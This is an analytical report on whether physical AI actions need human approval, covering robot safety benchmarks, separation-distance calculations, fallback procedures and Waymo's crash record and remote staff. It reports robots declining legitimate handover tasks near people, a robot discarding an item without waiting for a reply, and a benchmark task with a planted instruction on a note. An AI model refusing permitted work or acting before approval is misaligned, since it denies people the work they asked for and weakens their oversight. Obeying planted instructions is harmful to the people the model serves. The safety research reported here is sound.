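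Software agents share their errors too, and can repeat them much faster. But a retailer can cut off an assistant's access to the payment system in a minute, while a robot holding a resident halfway out of a chair can't simply switch off. Human approval helps against a shared error if many supervisors review the proposed movements independently, but much less if the faulty update also hides obstacles from their screens. Installing each update at a few sites first would deal with the problem more directly. LEA takes a similar approach by lifting its cap on fleet learning if each site controls what its robots adopt.

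The rarity of failures is the strongest argument for a ceiling that ignores performance, because a clean record isn't enough to rule out rare failures. The same problem arises with deleting backups, so this argument isn't specific to robots either.

The case for a fixed ceiling weakens as evidence of safe operation accumulates, and driverless cars already operate without anyone approving each manoeuvre. Alt and colleagues argue that cars are a poor guide to other robots because car safety centres on avoiding collisions. Most physical tasks require contact, and a multipurpose robot has a far larger range of tasks. A million safe trips down a corridor are little evidence that a robot can help somebody out of a bath. A fixed ceiling is therefore easier to defend for a multipurpose robot than for one that repeats a single task in one kind of place.

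Even if all five premises were entirely true, they would show only that physical actions need some strong safeguard. To conclude that it should be a person's approval, one must also assume the person would notice dangers that the model and the machine's other protections miss. This isn't obvious, given how often reviewers approve harmful requests, and it depends partly on how well models judge physical danger themselves.

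### The 30% figure and ASIMOV-2.0

Eide and Holt's main empirical evidence is that leading AI models violate physical safety constraints at a rate of "30% or greater". The figure comes from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that introduced a three-part benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0.

- Injury: 319 written scenarios based on reports from US hospital emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case. The model identifies the likely injury and its severity, then judges whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.
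- Video: 287 generated clips, each five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation turns dangerous. Among other questions, the model has to give the last moment at which somebody could have prevented the injury.
- Constraints: 164 generated images, each paired with a limit on the robot, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model points to the objects it can safely handle. If even one of its points lands on a forbidden object, the answer counts as a violation.

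Given written descriptions, the largest models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging whether a proposed action was safe, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment when intervening would help within half a second of the human answer in 56% of clips.

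Jindal and colleagues state in their introduction that no model had a violation rate below 30% on the constraints. Their results section gives a range from 38.6% to 75% of images, so Eide and Holt's figure is correct but imprecise.

The figure supports only part of what Eide and Holt claim. They describe a care-home resident who asks a robot for insulin it isn't authorised to give, and claim that ASIMOV demonstrates a failure rate above 30% at recognising such limits. But the images tested whether a model could tell a light box from a heavy one, or whether a particular gripper could hold an object. The highest error rates concerned the gripper's shape and type. A model could make those errors and still reliably refuse to hand out medicine.

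The rate isn't an estimate of errors in ordinary work either, because Jindal and colleagues designed the images to be difficult and kept only those in which human raters saw at least one forbidden object. A real robot could also have a load sensor that stops it from lifting a box that its model misclassified as light. But a real robot has to deal with faulty sensors and imprecise movements, which the images leave out.

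Such results are also hard to use in defence of a *fixed* ceiling, because models' judgement can improve. Jindal and colleagues found that every model did better with more computation for reasoning, and that further training on physical constraints produced models that outperformed all the leading ones. If poor judgement is the reason for a cap, the cap should rise once the judgement is good enough. Eide and Holt partly accept this. They propose that a robot should start provisional work near care-home residents only once the model's violation rate is below 15%. None of the models from September 2025 would have met that threshold on the ASIMOV-2.0 images.

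### Newer models on simulated and real robots

Google DeepMind released a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026, along with a new family of robot models. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark tests a model that plans a robot's work and hands the movements to a second model. The planning model should refuse unsafe calls between the two models, predict whether a task is possible, and ask for human help when it is uncertain. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the benchmark also covers decisions about payload, reach, and whether to stop or continue.

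These abilities matter for sign-off because a robot that can recognize when it needs approval could make routine movements without it. Parada describes the planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as Google's safest robotics model to date but gives no scores. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when somebody was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own claims, and doing better than other models doesn't establish how often this one fails.

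*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) reports failure rates for several current models. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm, each with a built-in hazard. In one task, the user asks the robot to put a cup on a coaster, and the robot has to go around a laptop in between. In another, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it. Other tasks test whether the robot refuses to put a phone in water, ignores an instruction on a note left in the scene, and remembers a food allergy from an earlier request.

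Zhu and colleagues ran the tasks with and without their own safety system. The system gives the planning model a written safety policy and adds a second, faster model that examines the camera images. This second model can reject the task, each proposed action, and any attempt to pour or open the gripper. The table shows how many runs ended in harm.

| Planning model | Simulation, no safety system | Simulation, with safety system | Real arm, no safety system | Real arm, with safety system |
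|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

"Harm" here includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. Every task contains a hazard, so the rates would be lower in ordinary work. But the table may make current models look safer on a real arm than they are, because Zhu and colleagues left out GPT-6 Luna, which moved the arm so unpredictably in preliminary tests that it put the operators at risk.

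The safety system clearly reduced harm, and it added less than 2% to the time per task for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the written policy and the automatic checks separately, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. They also designed both the tasks and the system that did well on them. A perfect score on 13 tasks is weak evidence, since a robot that caused harm in 20% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing all 13 without causing harm.

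The results near people are the most relevant to a ceiling. With the safety system, the four models that caused no harm on the real arm each safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks. None of the four completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing somebody a small knife. In some runs the robot lifted its arm and then declined to continue, and in others it moved the knife away from the person without handing it over. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. They therefore avoided harm near people partly by not completing the tasks, and the simulated trials did not reliably predict how they would behave with a real person present.

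The best current models are probably considerably better at recognizing physical danger than earlier ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in simulated households, though its tasks differ too much from RoboRisk's for a direct comparison. However, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test in which leading coding agents took about 30 minutes with a real arm to do tasks that take a person 20 seconds. A planning model that slow can't protect somebody who steps in front of the robot.

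None of these studies compares the models with a human supervisor who has to approve the same actions. In ASIMOV-2.0, human raters supplied the correct answers, so the benchmark can't measure how often a hurried person would get them wrong. The evidence supports a low cap for robots that work within reach of people, at least until somebody shows that the robots can do the work safely. It doesn't support a permanent cap or show that approving each action is the best safeguard.

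### Whether "physical" is the right test

The most serious objection to the CSA cap is that being physical is a poor proxy for being dangerous. A toy arm that stacks foam blocks can't hurt anyone, whereas a bank transfer may be impossible to recover and could bankrupt a small firm. Under a literal reading of the cap, somebody would also have to approve the retailer's assistant raising the office temperature by half a degree, because that is a physical action.

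A cap that covers too many actions can also make the dangerous ones less safe, because someone who has approved a hundred changes to the heating pays less attention to a request to open the loading-bay door onto a lorry.

The boundary of physical AI is also hard to draw. Alt and colleagues' definition excludes systems that act through human intermediaries. But *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* points out that an AI guiding a person through a repair can cause a physical injury just as one controlling a robot can. For example, if the AI wrongly tells a technician that the power is off, she may get an electric shock.

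Defining the category by a machine's appearance would be worse. In *nobody knows what a robot is*, the Foundation for American Innovation warns that legislators who lack a good measure of autonomy use a robot's form as a proxy. It warns that their laws will become obsolete as new forms appear. A company rule about "robots" would have the same weakness and might also miss the software that controls the loading-bay door.

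A ceiling could also depend on other criteria, such as the severity of the worst plausible harm, the energy or force the machine can deliver, or how closely it touches people. The table applies each criterion to five actions. "Yes" means the criterion gives a reason for a low ceiling.

| Action | Physical? | Severe harm possible? | High energy or force? | Close contact, as in LEA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
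| Toy arm stacks foam blocks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Assistant makes an irreversible £50,000 transfer | No | Yes | No | No |
| Robot carries a heavy pallet through a shared aisle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Light arm hands somebody a kitchen knife | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robot helps a resident stand up | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Energy has the advantage that engineers can measure it. A moving object's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A loaded robot that weighs 600 kg and travels at 1.5 metres per second carries 675 joules, and slowing it to 0.3 metres per second reduces that to 27 joules. A 100-gram block moved by a toy arm at half a metre per second carries about 0.01 joules. Limiting energy isn't enough, because a slow robot can still crush a foot against a rack. According to *From bits to atoms*, ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots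 that work alongside people, also limits force and pressure. A separate controller can enforce such limits without relying on the AI model's judgement.

But a robot can cause harm with very little force when the object it handles is dangerous, and limits on force and energy don't prevent this. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler, and note that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulated tasks, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for a user who could take only one.

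LEA's contact class has a different gap, because it depends on the closest contact that the task *requires* and leaves out accidental contact. Carrying a pallet doesn't require touching anyone, so it has no contact cap, even though the robot could run somebody over. LEA's other conditions, such as the supervised hours and the suspension after a near miss, still apply. The contact classes work best for care, where touching a frail person is the main source of danger.

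Severity gives the most sensible answer in all five rows, but only because each row starts from a correct assessment of the harm. In practice, the company that wants to deploy the robot often makes that assessment, and it can persuade itself that nobody will be in the robot's way. Whether an action moves something in the material world is much harder to dispute. The best defence of a physical ceiling is therefore that a manager under pressure can't easily reason her way around it, even though it gives obviously wrong answers in some cases.

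A better rule would combine the two. The ceiling would depend on severity, so it would cover the bank transfer. A physical action would count as severe unless someone showed otherwise. The evidence would have to come from limits on the machine itself, such as motors too weak to injure anyone, not from its record or its owner's assurances. The evidence would also have to account for the objects within the machine's reach. A weak arm that stacks foam blocks in a playroom would need no approval, but the same arm would need it in a kitchen, where it could pick up a knife or tip over a kettle.

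## What sign-off can mean for a moving machine

A requirement that a person approve each action of a kitchen robot arm doesn't specify what counts as an action. Suppose the arm's controller sends its motors 500 commands a second. If a person took eight seconds to judge each command, about as long as participants in Yan's experiment spent on everyday requests, approving one second of movement would take more than an hour. "Approval of each action" must therefore refer to something much larger than a motor command, and its size determines how much of the movement the person controls.

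### Five units of approval

Suppose the retailer's robot has to clear pallets from aisle 4. A supervisor could approve the job in any of these units.

| What she approves | Example | What she leaves to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Clear aisle 4 before the lorry arrives | Which pallets to move, in what order, where to and how |
| A plan | Take these six pallets to the loading dock | The route and the handling of each pallet |
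| A skill (a ready-made routine) | Pick up pallet 17 | The angle of approach, the speed and the grip |
| A path | Follow this line to the dock at walking pace | Steering, braking and small detours |
| A single movement | Go forward 30 centimetres | Motor commands, balance and stopping |

In a test run of Thea, the robot software from Wang and colleagues, a user asked for a bottle of water and accepted orange juice instead. The robot took 12 physical actions to deliver it: two longer trips, eight short moves of its base, one grasp and one placement. Approving each action would have taken 12 decisions, three of them about moves of five centimetres or less, whereas approving the goal would have taken one. The grasp would count as a single request even though it covers everything the arm and hand do.

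Plan approval wouldn't work for Thea, because there is no fixed plan to approve. The language model chooses each action after receiving the result of the last one, so the robot can adapt when somebody has closed a door or moved a cup. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an alternative in which a planner proposes a plan with explicit constraints and success criteria, and a separate program with stricter permissions carries it out. That program would have to stop and ask if the door were closed. The robot would take longer, but its actions would still match the plan the supervisor approved.

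A robot's path is easier to judge than its goal, since the person approving it can see on a map whether it crosses, for example, a packing area. But a path goes out of date faster, so the approval should state the speed, the load, the width of any detour and the time by which the robot must set off. If the robot can't keep to those terms, it should stop and ask for approval again.

No single unit of approval suits every task, so a sensible approach is to ask for approval wherever the danger changes. The pallet robot might need it once before the trip and again before entering the bay where people are loading a lorry. A robot that helps a care-home resident stand up might need it immediately before taking her weight. This approach would also give the CSA cap, under which a person must approve each physical action, a workable definition of "action" as a stretch of movement during which the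 hazards stay the same.

### The layers below the approval

Whichever unit the supervisor chooses, software makes the remaining decisions. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language typically divides them among three layers.

1. A language or vision model interprets the request and proposes a step, such as fetching pallet 17.
2. A planner turns the step into a path, and a control program turns the path into motor commands.
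3. A safety controller compares the robot's speed, its force or its distance from people with set limits. It slows or stops the robot when necessary, whatever the upper layers have requested.

In *Legislating the Future for Physical AI in Agile Manufacturing*, Liang and Li similarly divide factory systems into perception, planning and control, and propose tying the limits on a robot's behaviour to safety-certified equipment. Xu recommends combining a language-model planner with specialised controllers that can meet timing and safety constraints. But those controllers learn from demonstrations or by trial and error, and Xu warns that a program trained to copy demonstrations can drift into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Such controllers belong in the second layer, since the third needs rules simple enough for an engineer to check.

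Each lower layer can add its own protection. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes an arm whose planner confines it to a region above the cutting board. The arm also needs speed and torque limits on its joints and a way to stop immediately, in line with ISO/TS 15066. Those limits would still apply if the planner mistakenly sent the arm towards a worker.

The safety controller has to slow or stop the robot without waiting for approval, because someone could be hurt before anyone read the request. A late stop can crush a foot, whereas an unnecessary one usually delays work by only a few seconds. The controller may not start a new task. This is compatible with a low ceiling on autonomy, because the ceiling limits what the robot may begin. Restarting needs more care than stopping. ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications,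 includes restart interlocks and protection against unexpected restarts (ISO, 2025).

### How much distance a robot must keep

One way to set the safety controller's limits is to work out how close a person can come before the robot must stop. ISO/TS 15066 calls this the *protective separation distance*. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* quotes its definition as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. The distance must leave the robot enough room to stop before a collision, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes updating it in real time as the robot or the person moves. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066's requirements, and anyone who claims to meet the 2025 standard must follow its annex on separation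 distance.

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

Each symbol is a distance. Suppose an arm at the retailer's packing station moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react to a person, and then takes another 0.4 seconds to brake evenly to a halt. The last three values in the table are also assumptions.

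| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m |
| *Sr* | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| *Ss* | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.20 m |
| *C* | How far part of a body can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| *Zd* | Uncertainty about the person's position | 0.05 m |
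| *Zr* | Uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| *Sp* | Protective separation distance | 1.36 m |

The arm must therefore begin stopping when somebody comes within 1.36 metres. More than half of this distance allows for the person's movement, at an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, uses the same speed for three-dimensional detection zones. Somebody running at 3 metres a second would raise the total to 2.06 metres, so the assumed speed isn't a worst case.

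Slowing the arm reduces the separation distance by more than it reduces the braking distance, because the person also has less time to approach while the arm stops. At half a metre a second, with the same braking force, the arm would stop in 0.2 seconds and the separation distance would fall to 0.84 metres.

ISO 10218-2 covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare, household use, places open to the public, lifting or transporting people, and the hazards of driving a robot on a mobile platform. It was written for machines like the packing arm, not care-home robots. Any moving machine needs time to react and brake, so the same arithmetic is a useful starting point elsewhere, though a frail resident may need a larger margin than a warehouse worker.

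Keeping this distance slows production, so researchers are looking for ways to reduce the delay. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that existing sensors can't tell a passing automated vehicle from a person, so the robot slows down for both. They propose a shorter distance for vehicles, and in a proof of concept their thermal cameras detected people up to four metres away. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes using trained models to locate people, so that a robot can speed up when they are far enough away. Both ideas make the safety layer rely more on judgement, when it should rely on it least. For example, clothing and helmets weaken a person's heat signal, and a worker whom the software mistook for a vehicle would get too little space. If the controller can't identify something, it should treat it as a person.

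### A remote supervisor's two seconds

A supervisor with a stop button is a poor substitute for the safety controller. If she watches from another building and takes 2 seconds to notice a danger and press the button, a robot moving at 1 metre a second travels 2 metres before it begins to brake, and somebody may be walking towards it during that time. The table shows the formula's results with her reaction time and the other values unchanged from the packing arm.

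| What starts the stop | Reaction time | Robot's travel before braking | Separation distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller | 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 1.36 m |
| Remote supervisor with a stop button | 2 s | 2 m | 6.30 m |
| Supervisor judging a request while the robot moves | 8 s | 8 m | 21.90 m |

A half-second lag in the video feed would add 1.3 metres to either of the supervisor's distances. The two-second reaction time also applies only if she is watching, and Uber's operator in Tempe wasn't. To stop the robot travelling more than half a metre while she reacts, the retailer would have to limit it to a quarter of a metre a second, which is slow for a machine that has to cross a whole warehouse.

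Her judgement is much more useful before the robot moves. If it stands still in a safe place while she decides whether the trip should happen, taking 20 seconds delays the trip but endangers nobody. The picture she approved may be out of date by then, so the robot should use its sensors again just before setting off to check that the way is clear.

### One action at a time in Thea

Thea follows part of this pattern. Its language model can request only one action per turn and receives the result before choosing the next. On the main test robot, a wheeled machine with two arms, each direct move of the base covers at most 80 centimetres, and the automatic check for nearby obstacles can shorten it. The software also has a *failure budget*, a limit on failures after which the robot makes no more attempts.

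The 80-centimetre limit doesn't cover every kind of movement. A single call to the navigation tool can send the robot to another part of the building. In a demonstration on a different robot, a humanoid walked forward 3 metres in a single move while carrying a basket of snacks towards a seated man. "One action at a time" guarantees a pause between actions, but the pause limits the harm from a mistake only if each action is short or something else can interrupt it.

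Thea can ask the user a question and wait for the answer, for instance when several objects match the request or the robot is about to touch something personal. It can also send a notice and carry on. The model chooses whether to use either, so neither is an approval gate. When the user picked orange juice, he decided what the robot should fetch but didn't approve any of its movements.

Another demonstration began without instruction from the user. The robot waited until nobody was at a desk, read its rules for tidying, and identified an empty juice bottle as rubbish. It notified the absent user and threw the bottle away without waiting for a reply. That's harmless with an empty bottle, but the same sequence in a laboratory could destroy a sample. Thea can also store an answer as a lasting preference so that it doesn't ask again. Permission to move somebody's bag on Monday could then apply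 every day, with no expiry date.

Wang and colleagues compared Thea with five other systems for controlling the main test robot. The tasks were to put one object in a basket, clear a whole table into a basket, and carry an object from one table to another. Each system had 20 attempts at each of the first two tasks and 15 at the third, but they left one system out of the third because it can't take instructions in words. Thea had the highest success rate on all three. Its lead was small on the simplest task and grew with difficulty, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to its ability to notice failures and try again.

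A separate AI model judges whether each grasp or placement worked. It receives the camera images and a description of the intended result, but not the planning model's reasoning. It was right in 93.3% of 90 test cases, which were split equally among successes, failures and unfinished actions. In its six errors, it judged two failures and four unfinished actions to be successes.

Wang and colleagues use this accuracy to estimate how much retrying helps. If each step works 80% of the time, a five-step task without retries succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With up to five attempts per step and a judge that is right 93% of the time, the success rate rises to 91%. Nearly all the remaining 9% comes from failures that the judge mistakes for successes. The estimate assumes that attempts are independent, but a failed first attempt could knock the object over or break it.

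For a robot near people, a false success can be more dangerous than a visible failure. If the judge wrongly reports that a resident has a firm hold of her walking frame, the robot may let go. A higher success rate doesn't make a robot safer, because it can complete every delivery and still bump into people. The experiments measured task completion and the judge's accuracy, not collisions, near misses or how often the robot asked when it should have. Wang and colleagues leave force limits and safety around people for later work. They also acknowledge that Thea can't yet act in real time, that its record of object positions is coarse, and that use outside the laboratory remains an open problem. Thea is a good example of how to pause a robot between actions and check its work, but the experiments don't show that the robot can work safely among people.

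### When nobody answers

If a clerk doesn't answer a request for an £80 refund, the request can expire and the money stays where it is. A robot standing safely can also let its request expire and stay where it is. A robot halfway through a doorway with a tray of soup can't simply do that, because it is blocking the door and the soup may spill.

Eide and Holt's fallback steps for LEA cover cases such as a meal-delivery robot that finds a chair in its way, asks a nurse whether it may take another corridor, and gets no reply within 30 seconds.

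- F1, secure any held object: the robot steadies the tray.
- F2, announce its status: it tells people nearby that it is waiting for help.
- F3, withdraw to a safe position: it backs out of the doorway into a marked bay.
- F4, notify the responsible person: it sends a message to the named member of staff.
- F5, wait for a person to intervene.

The robot never treats silence as consent to take the other corridor. But F3, the withdrawal, is itself a physical action, and by this point nobody is available to approve it. The care home therefore has to authorise it in advance, specifying a route, a speed and a place to wait, and the safety controller has to remain active throughout. If the way back is blocked too, the robot should stay where it is.

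The order is sensible for a robot carrying soup, since backing away before steadying the tray could scald somebody. It makes less sense for notifying the nurse, because a message takes no time to send and withdrawing might take a minute. The robot could alert the nurse as soon as it began F1. Eide and Holt also set no limit on how long F5 may last. This matters at night, when few staff are on duty, and their proposed certification for healthcare robots includes tests of autonomous night shifts of 8 to 12 hours. The care home should name a second person for the robot to contact and decide when someone has to go and look.

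The same question separates SAE Levels 3 and 4. In Caltrans' *Table 5A-1. Automation Levels* (2025), a draft for California's manual on traffic signs and signals, only the Level 4 system keeps driving if the person doesn't respond appropriately to a request to intervene. A robot that depends on a remote approver is like a Level 3 system unless it has a safe course of action if the approver doesn't answer.

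### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine is safe only if it can safely stay in the position where it stopped. For example, a robot may have lifted a resident halfway out of her chair when its safety controller detects a fault. Cutting power to the motors might drop her, and freezing the arms could leave her hanging in a painful position. Tightening the grip, a natural reading of "secure any held object", could injure her. The best response to the fault is probably to lower her slowly back into the chair, which requires the robot to keep moving.

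The industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 already has separate provisions for emergency, protective and normal stops, and others for loss of power, holding a position, and moving a robot without drive power. The last matters when an arm has pinned somebody against a table, because an arm that stops and locks keeps pressing, and people nearby need a way to push it off. The standard doesn't cover lifting people, so the designer of a robot that lifts people can't assume these provisions are enough.

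A car travelling at 30 metres a second on a motorway covers 60 metres while a remote supervisor takes 2 seconds to react. If it then stops in its lane, the cars behind may hit it. Reaching the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car has to steer, signal and change lanes on the way, and nobody has time to approve each step. It must also be able to do this with a damaged sensor or no connection to the supervisor, since either fault may be why it is stopping.

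For such tasks, the supervisor has to consider how the action could end before allowing it to begin. Before the robot lifts a resident, a carer should be within reach, the chair should be locked, and the robot should have enough reserve power to put the resident down. The carer's approval should cover both the lift and an immediate return to the chair, so that the robot never holds the resident in the air while waiting for permission to lower her.

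## Physical systems that already act without sign-off, and what the law requires

Many machines already take physical actions without anyone approving them first. Driverless taxis choose when to turn and brake, and ordinary cars brake by themselves when a driver reacts too late. Fighter jets pull out of dives while the pilot is unconscious, and implanted defibrillators shock patients' hearts. The CSA cap on physical actions, read literally, would forbid all of this, so the safety records of these machines are the best available test of such a cap.

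### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The totals in the first two rows below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

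| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. By the Poisson method used earlier for the care-home robot, the true average over that distance could be as high as 7.8 at 95% confidence, which is still 87% below the human figure. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

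Waymo's staff produced this analysis from crash reports that the company must file with NHTSA. They publish the data and have described their methods in peer-reviewed journals, so outsiders can check the calculations. The human figures cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human injury-crash rate because it assumes that 32% of those crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

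The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics therefore think the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. That seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because emergency braking chiefly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is smallest for that type and twice as large at intersections. Waymo also cites a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone, so it's hard to say how much smaller Waymo's lead over them would be.

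### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

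The result varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes did.

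Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on surface streets in these cities. They don't show this for driverless cars in general, because the other companies don't publish how many driverless miles their cars drive. IIHS's president, David Harkey, also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

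### Freeways and school buses

A good record applies to the operational design domain in which the cars built it up, as Waymo's trouble on freeways shows. The company began using freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides the following May and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars, after their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After freeway service resumed, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

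The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by barring driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state from 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that the cars may still use surface streets and that the ban will last until there is enough evidence that they can drive safely on freeways. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in other states. It announced a recall over closed freeway lanes on 20 November but was still working on the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

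The DMV narrowed the operating domain without changing the level of autonomy. This was proportionate, because the evidence from surface streets was still good but had little bearing on driving near workers behind cones on a freeway.

School buses are a harder case because Waymo's overall record is strong in the domain where its cars encounter them. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars that might pass a stopped school bus with flashing red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the fix (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Injury rates can miss this kind of error for years because most cars that illegally pass a school bus don't hit a child, so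 operators need to track specific dangerous behaviours as well as total crashes.

### What remote staff decide

Remote staff advise Waymo's cars but don't approve their driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the staff don't continuously monitor the cars. Each car's software chooses the speed, steering and braking, and decides when to ask for advice. When it can't interpret a situation, it sends the staff a question, and it can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

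Staff have more control after a crash. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based response team can move a stopped car. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

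A person's answer can also make a safe situation worse. That same month, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt asking if the bus had active signals. A remote agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB found that six vehicles in all passed the bus and none crashed. The car would have obeyed the law if it had responded to its uncertainty by staying stopped.

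*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites this incident as a reason to doubt the assurances of the seven companies it questioned, which all claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The report suggests that the agent may have lacked a US driving licence, as many of Waymo's overseas staff do, but the agent was in Michigan. Its more important finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how often the staff are wrong or how much the cars depend on them. Remote staff also have more control at some companies than at others. Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph, which makes them operators rather than advisers.

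### When waiting would cause the harm

A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in two seconds, more than twice its braking distance on a dry road. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision and the driver hasn't reacted enough. In 2017 the IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino compared cars with and without such systems. A warning alone reduced the rate at which cars ran into the one in front by 27%, while a warning combined with automatic braking reduced it by 50%. On these figures, leaving the decision to brake to the driver loses nearly half of the benefit.

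Emergency braking can also cause harm, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Designers limit this risk by making the system wait until a collision is close. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began using in 2014, also waits. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could recover, the system rolls it upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

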